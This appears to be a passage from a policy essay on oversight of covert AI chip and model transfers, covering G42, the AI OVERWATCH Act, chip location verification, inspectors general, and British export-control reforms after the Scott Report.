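The parties kept the payment quiet for a year, but it was a private interest, which the five tests do not measure. Their silence may not have broken a disclosure rule, since Trump was not yet president when the deal was signed and his 2025 income was due to appear in a financial disclosure the following year. Officials released that disclosure in June 2026.

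The third test has also received too little attention because the debate has been almost entirely about China. G42 has reportedly worked on AI surveillance systems, and members of Congress have cited credible evidence that the UAE arms the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group in Sudan's civil war. Any official assessment of what the Emirati government itself might do with the chips, or pass on to its clients, would bear directly on their likely use.

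An inquiry could learn the most from the first American document that proposed an allocation of chips for G42 itself. If officials drafted it under Biden, or if Commerce staff proposed it before 16 January 2025, the private explanation is much weaker. If it first appeared after the purchase, came from the White House and had no support from the department's own analysts, the alliance explanation would need much better evidence than is now public.

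## Choosing safeguards, and whether secrecy is worth its cost

Answering most of the open questions about G42 depends on seeing papers that officials still hold. Safeguards are rules that would require officials to give overseers such papers without waiting for a scandal, and each would mean some loss of secrecy. Officials who quietly supply allies consider that loss serious, and some of their arguments are good.

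### The case for quiet transfers

One argument for secrecy, from Carson's study of secret wars, is that a rival government is under less pressure to retaliate if it can pretend not to have noticed. Clients may also refuse help that they cannot deny. In the 1980s Pakistan let weapons through to the Afghan resistance while denying that it did so, and the CIA at first bought mostly Soviet-designed arms, which the fighters could plausibly have captured. An announcement in Washington might have closed the route. Publicity can also endanger sources. If a government publicly says it refused a buyer because the buyer works for a missile programme, the buyer learns that somebody talked or is reading its messages.

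Publicity can also provoke the country that a decision targets. Feith (2026), a former Trump administration official, told the Senate Banking Committee in *AI and the American Dream* that the administration shelved its rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies because Beijing threatened retaliation. Meanwhile, Commerce reportedly used private is-informed letters to restrict business with one Chinese chip factory. Feith considers the letters no substitute for public listings, but a private restriction that takes effect does more than a public one that officials withdraw.

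When a client is under attack, a model that finds flaws in the client's power grid is most useful in the days before the enemy finds the same flaws. Waiting a month for legislators could make it useless.

The remaining argument for secrecy is that clients who dislike scrutiny will buy elsewhere. A former congressman makes a version of it in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American controls. But those buyers were avoiding the burden of the licensing rules, and would have had the same reason to leave if every licence had been secret.

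### Whether a closed briefing is enough

Most of these arguments support hiding a transfer from foreign governments, the press and the public, but not from a few cleared legislators. The Afghan programme is the best evidence that a secret can survive closed briefings. The intelligence committees knew about it, and Congress paid for it through the classified budget, in some years giving the CIA more than it had asked for. Newspapers reported the supply line long before the war ended, but Pakistan could still deny it, as it needed to.

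The need for speed does not justify withholding notice from legislators either, because a briefing takes an hour. Waiting periods cause the delay, and a law can require immediate notice while letting officials shorten the wait in an emergency. A client might object to American legislators knowing at all, but officials would still have to follow the law.

Briefings do sometimes leak, as officials object, but the executive's own record is no better. In 1987 Oliver North told the Iran–Contra committees that talkative members of Congress had endangered operations, citing the interception of a plane carrying the hijackers of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*. Newsweek then reported that North had been a source for its story about the interception. Crypto AG's secret came out through a copy of the CIA's own history.

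A more serious problem is that a briefing can silence the people who receive it. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was one of the few members of Congress briefed on the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance programme. He sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he could not evaluate the programme because the rules kept him from consulting staff or lawyers, and he put a copy in a sealed envelope. Nothing changed before the New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005. The briefing let officials say that Congress knew, but Rockefeller could not do anything useful with the information.

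AI would make this worse, because a member who hears that a client is getting "decision-support software" needs an engineer to explain whether it sorts maintenance records or picks targets. Briefings are therefore a good answer to the case for secrecy only if members can bring cleared technical staff, keep access to the documents and record objections that the agency must preserve. The briefings must also be true, and Richard Barlow said the testimony on Pakistan's F-16s was false.

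### Advance notice of chip exports

The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress advance notice of AI chip sales to China and a few other countries. Its House version copies the law on arms sales. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*, Congress would have 30 days to review an export and could stop it by joint resolution. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article from December 2026, still describes the act as letting Congress block licences.

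The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) has no such procedure. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it on 30 April with Elizabeth Warren and others. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would send two committees the application, the proposed licence and its supporting analyses. Congress could then stop the sale only by passing an ordinary law.

| Version | What Congress would receive | Special vote to block a licence | Ban on the most powerful chips |
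|---|---|---|---|
| House committee, January 2026 | Notice 30 days before approval, 60 in the summer recess | Yes | Yes, with no waiver |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | The application, proposed licence, certifications and analyses, on similar deadlines | No | Yes, with no end date |
| Senate defence bill, July 2026, in the sponsor's summary | Certifications before approval | None listed | 18 months |
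| Final defence bill, December 2026, in press reports | Text not yet public | Unknown | At least 18 months |

Losing the vote may matter less than it seems, since Congress has never stopped an arms sale by voting against it. The copy of the application is more useful to an inquiry. If a House subcommittee had held the original licences for Iraq, Commerce Department officials would have gained nothing by rewriting the entry for military trucks.

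The certifications could matter even more, depending on their wording. Reagan could certify that Pakistan did not "possess" a bomb because the word was so narrow. The April bill is much broader. Officials would have to certify that the government has no information that the end user supports, "directly or indirectly", China's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking capabilities. Probably no official could have signed that for Tencent, given the Pentagon's listing.

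But the version in the Senate defence bill may be weaker. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) says Commerce would certify, among other things, that a sale would not violate existing end-user controls. BIS does not treat the Pentagon's list as such a control, so an official could probably certify this for a sale to Tencent. An aide with the final text should look for this clause first.

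The act would not have covered G42's chips, because it applies only to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and any other country under an American arms embargo that the secretary of state designates. It could also leave fewer licence records elsewhere, because the April bill exempts "trusted" American companies from some licence requirements for chips that they own and control in most other countries. These companies would have to meet security standards and undergo yearly audits or attest that they comply. An investigator looking at an American-run data centre in the Gulf would therefore need those audits in place of a licence file.

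The drawbacks are delay, the cancellation of existing licences and, according to the industry, lost customers. Townhall's contributor notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, and blames American controls for giving it the opportunity. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without any comparable American controls, so controls cannot be driving its self-reliance. That is a fair answer about China's motive, but it does not show that Huawei would have sold as many chips if it had been competing with Nvidia.

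In July senators put the bill in the manager's amendment, a package of agreed changes to the defence bill. The ban fell from two years to 18 months, and Democrats blocked debate on the whole defence bill because of the Iran war and its price, according to a news report that the Office of Senator Jim Banks reposted as *Tech* (2026). *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reported that the House had passed a defence bill without comparable provisions. On 3 December Tim Scott gave the last approval the measure needed from congressional leaders, and *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) cites unnamed people who say it had changed little.

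Both houses must still pass the defence bill. Accounts of what the act now contains also differ. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a revised draft that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, while Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got a related measure, the GAIN AI Act, dropped at the same stage.

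### Publishing licence data

Commerce could also publish every chip licence after a fixed delay, naming the buyer, any installer, the quantity and whether the goods had shipped. The names matter most. According to Lau and colleagues, the New York Times found that officials had approved about two dozen Chinese companies as H200 buyers or server assemblers, including some with ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military. If Commerce had published the licences within six months, reporters could have visited Maginfra and New Matrix by the summer of 2026. British-style statistics would not have made this possible because they omit names.

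Publication would let competitors learn who a company's customers are, a real harm that shrinks with time. Beijing would also see which of its companies had asked for American chips against its wishes. Publishing refusals is riskier because naming a refused buyer can expose a source, so it might be sensible to publish approvals and disclose refusals only to committees.

No such rule is close to being adopted. The confidentiality provision in the Export Control Reform Act still stands, and the April Senate bill would send applications to committees without publishing them. But Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, so they will be able to order further releases like Brian Mast's. That kind of disclosure depends on which party holds the majority, and it is least reliable when the president's party does.

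### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require that advanced chips sent abroad carry some means of tracking their location or monitoring inventory. One method relies on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in four milliseconds, the signal took at most two milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

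Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. A quick response therefore shows that the chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't show that it has been moved. A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but the lack of a response would be a reason to visit the warehouse. Extracting the chip's secret key would defeat the check.

If Megaspeed's chips did move to China, as investigators suspect, location checks could have shown it within days. The Business Times cites Gregory Meeks as saying that Jensen Huang accepted under oath on 1 December that some of the company's chips had ended up in China. Huang maintained that Nvidia never knowingly sold chips to a customer it expected to divert them. Location checks would not catch rentals, which the remote-access rule covers.

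They would not stop a government that wanted the diversion to continue, either. But each alert would be a dated warning about a particular buyer, which is evidence that most cases of toleration lack. To be useful against covert support, the alerts have to reach someone outside the office under suspicion. The published summaries of the bill say only that Commerce would set the requirement, so an aide should check who else would receive the alerts.

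The Townhall contributor quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association calling the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia weakened that objection on 30 November, when it said it would require overseas neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for American government audits. Nobody has yet shown that the software would defeat a determined smuggler, and allied governments may dislike an American company knowing where their chips are. The bill is in the same defence package as the AI OVERWATCH Act.

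### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

An inspector general can read an agency's files without the agency head's permission, and the Commerce Department's inspector general found the altered Iraqi licence entries. The office costs little, but a president can dismiss the inspector general. After the dismissal of Steve Linick, the State Department's inspector general, Congress required presidents to give it detailed reasons 30 days before removing one. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once without that notice. A federal judge held in September 2025 that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

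Stronger protection against removal would face objections based on the president's constitutional powers. A more modest rule would require the office to send the committees a list of its open inquiries on the day its head leaves. Under that rule, Congress would have learned at once what Linick was working on.

Whistleblowers in the intelligence agencies have weaker protection than most federal employees. In 1995 Richard Nuccio, a State Department official, told Robert Torricelli, a member of the House Intelligence Committee, that a Guatemalan colonel linked to two killings had been a paid CIA source. Torricelli made the information public, and Nuccio lost his access to classified information. In 1998 Congress created a formal route for whistleblowers to reach the intelligence committees through the inspector general.

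In August 2019 an intelligence official used that route to complain about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, at a time when the White House was holding back military aid to the country. The acting director of national intelligence withheld the complaint, but the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, told the committees that it existed, and they received it about six weeks after the official filed it. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April. The route therefore works, though at some risk to those who use it. A 2014 statute forbids reprisals against intelligence staff, but the executive branch still does most of the enforcing. The pending bill to reward people who report smuggled chips would not change that.

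### Reporting loans and guarantees

Part of this safeguard already exists. The Export-Import Bank has long had to send Congress a statement before it approves a loan or guarantee of $100 million or more. A similar rule for the AI exports programme could cover every kind of federal finance and include the dissenting votes of the agencies consulted. Congress lacked those votes in the case of Iraq's farm guarantees, although the guarantees themselves were public.

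Reporting by the lender matters because the borrower may be hiding the debt. In 2013 and 2014, state companies in Mozambique borrowed about $2 billion, with government guarantees, for a coastal surveillance system, patrol boats and a tuna fleet. Ministers hid more than $1 billion of this debt from parliament and the International Monetary Fund until 2016. The foreign banks knew what they had lent, so requiring them to publish it would have exposed the guarantees years earlier. Such a requirement would not have caught the BNL loans, which the Atlanta staff hid from headquarters.

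The main drawback of publishing loan terms is that lenders who do so may lose clients to lenders who do not. This is a real risk because Chinese state banks use confidentiality clauses. Reporting the terms in confidence to the legislatures of both countries would reduce the risk, but no AI bill before Congress at the end of 2026 is known to require this.

### Britain after the Scott Report

Britain replaced its export control law six years after the Scott Report. The old law, an emergency act from 1939, did not require ministers to state their criteria or report what they licensed. The Export Control Act 2002 requires them to publish guidance on the general principles of licensing and lay it before Parliament, and officials must have regard to that guidance. If three junior ministers agreed secret new wording today, as they did in 1988, they would be departing from a statute as well as a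 convention. The act also lets ministers control arms brokers and the electronic transfer of software and technical knowledge, which makes it better suited to AI than a law about goods at ports.

Other changes came sooner. In December 1996 the government said that ministers would no longer claim immunity for whole classes of documents, only for particular papers whose disclosure would cause real harm. In 1997 the House of Commons resolved that ministers must give it accurate and truthful information. From 1999 the government published yearly reports on arms exports, and four select committees examined them jointly.

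The war in Yemen tested these reforms. Ministers told Parliament they had assessed that the Saudi-led coalition, which was using British weapons, had not broken humanitarian law. On 21 July 2016, the last sitting day before the summer, the Foreign Office corrected those answers because it had reached no such conclusion. In June 2019 the Court of Appeal held the licensing process unlawful because the government had not assessed whether past strikes had broken the law. The judges found signs that in early 2016 officials had stopped trying to make such assessments, a change the government had not announced.

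Ministers had again changed their practice without telling Parliament, and had again given it wrong answers. This time the correction took months, and campaigners could challenge the decision in court. Part of the hearing was secret, with security-cleared lawyers representing the campaigners' interests, so that judges could consider intelligence without making it public. But the ruling only paused licensing, which the government resumed in July 2020 after reassessing the strikes and calling any violations isolated incidents.

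Britain has improved most in what it publishes and in what courts can examine afterwards, though its published figures leave out the value of goods shipped under open licences, which allow repeated deliveries. Parliament's joint committee depended on four others for its members and was slow to start work after elections. The Business and Trade Committee took over from it in 2024. The joint committee had asked for prior scrutiny of licences around 2000, but the government refused. Sweden shows that prior scrutiny is feasible. Its licensing agency confidentially consults an Export Control Council, which includes members from the parties in parliament, before deciding important cases. An American reformer might therefore insist most on confidential advance notice, which Britain never adopted.

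### Whether open models make all this pointless

A sceptic can object that none of these safeguards is worth the trouble if anyone can get the capability anyway. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were only months behind the best closed ones, and the UK AI Security Institute's findings in July suggested the same. If so, a government that secretly gave a client a closed model's weights would be giving it a few months' advantage.

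The objection is strong for a small client that wants to run one model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes about 1,000 gigabytes. An H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so one server with eight of them has just enough memory. A group of hackers could plausibly afford that server without state support.

A lead of a few months can still matter a great deal in hacking. In the July tests, the best closed models were far better than Kimi K3 at exploiting browser flaws. A client with early access could exploit such flaws before defenders repaired them, and an average lag would not reflect this advantage.

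Larger uses, such as transcribing a country's telephone calls or training a new model, take thousands of chips, which a download does not include. Feith, who wants Congress to pass the chip bills, argues that computing power will probably decide the competition between the United States and China. He cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that American companies would produce about 6.89 million chips equivalent to Nvidia's B300 in 2026, against 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei. He also says that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, so Huawei's 572,000 chips in half a year are worth about 72,000 to 114,000 of Nvidia's. At that rate, Huawei's full-year output would be near or somewhat above the top of the institute's estimate for Huawei, but still below 4 per cent of American production.

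Smuggling matters for the same reason. Feith cites an estimate that the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The middle figure, about 660,000, would be a third of China's total AI computing power. If that is roughly right, officials who tolerate smuggling give a client more than it could get from any download.

Integration and trained people are also scarce. To choose targets, a model needs feeds from drones and radar, accurate maps, a link to the weapons and months of testing on the client's own footage. Open models come with none of this. The UAE had plenty of money when it set up Project Raven but still recruited former American intelligence staff, and armed groups have gained mostly human skill from recent wars. An inquiry with few staff should therefore spend most of its time on chips, contractors and the movements of engineers.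 It should give copied weights the same attention when a closed model can do something dangerous that no open model can yet do.
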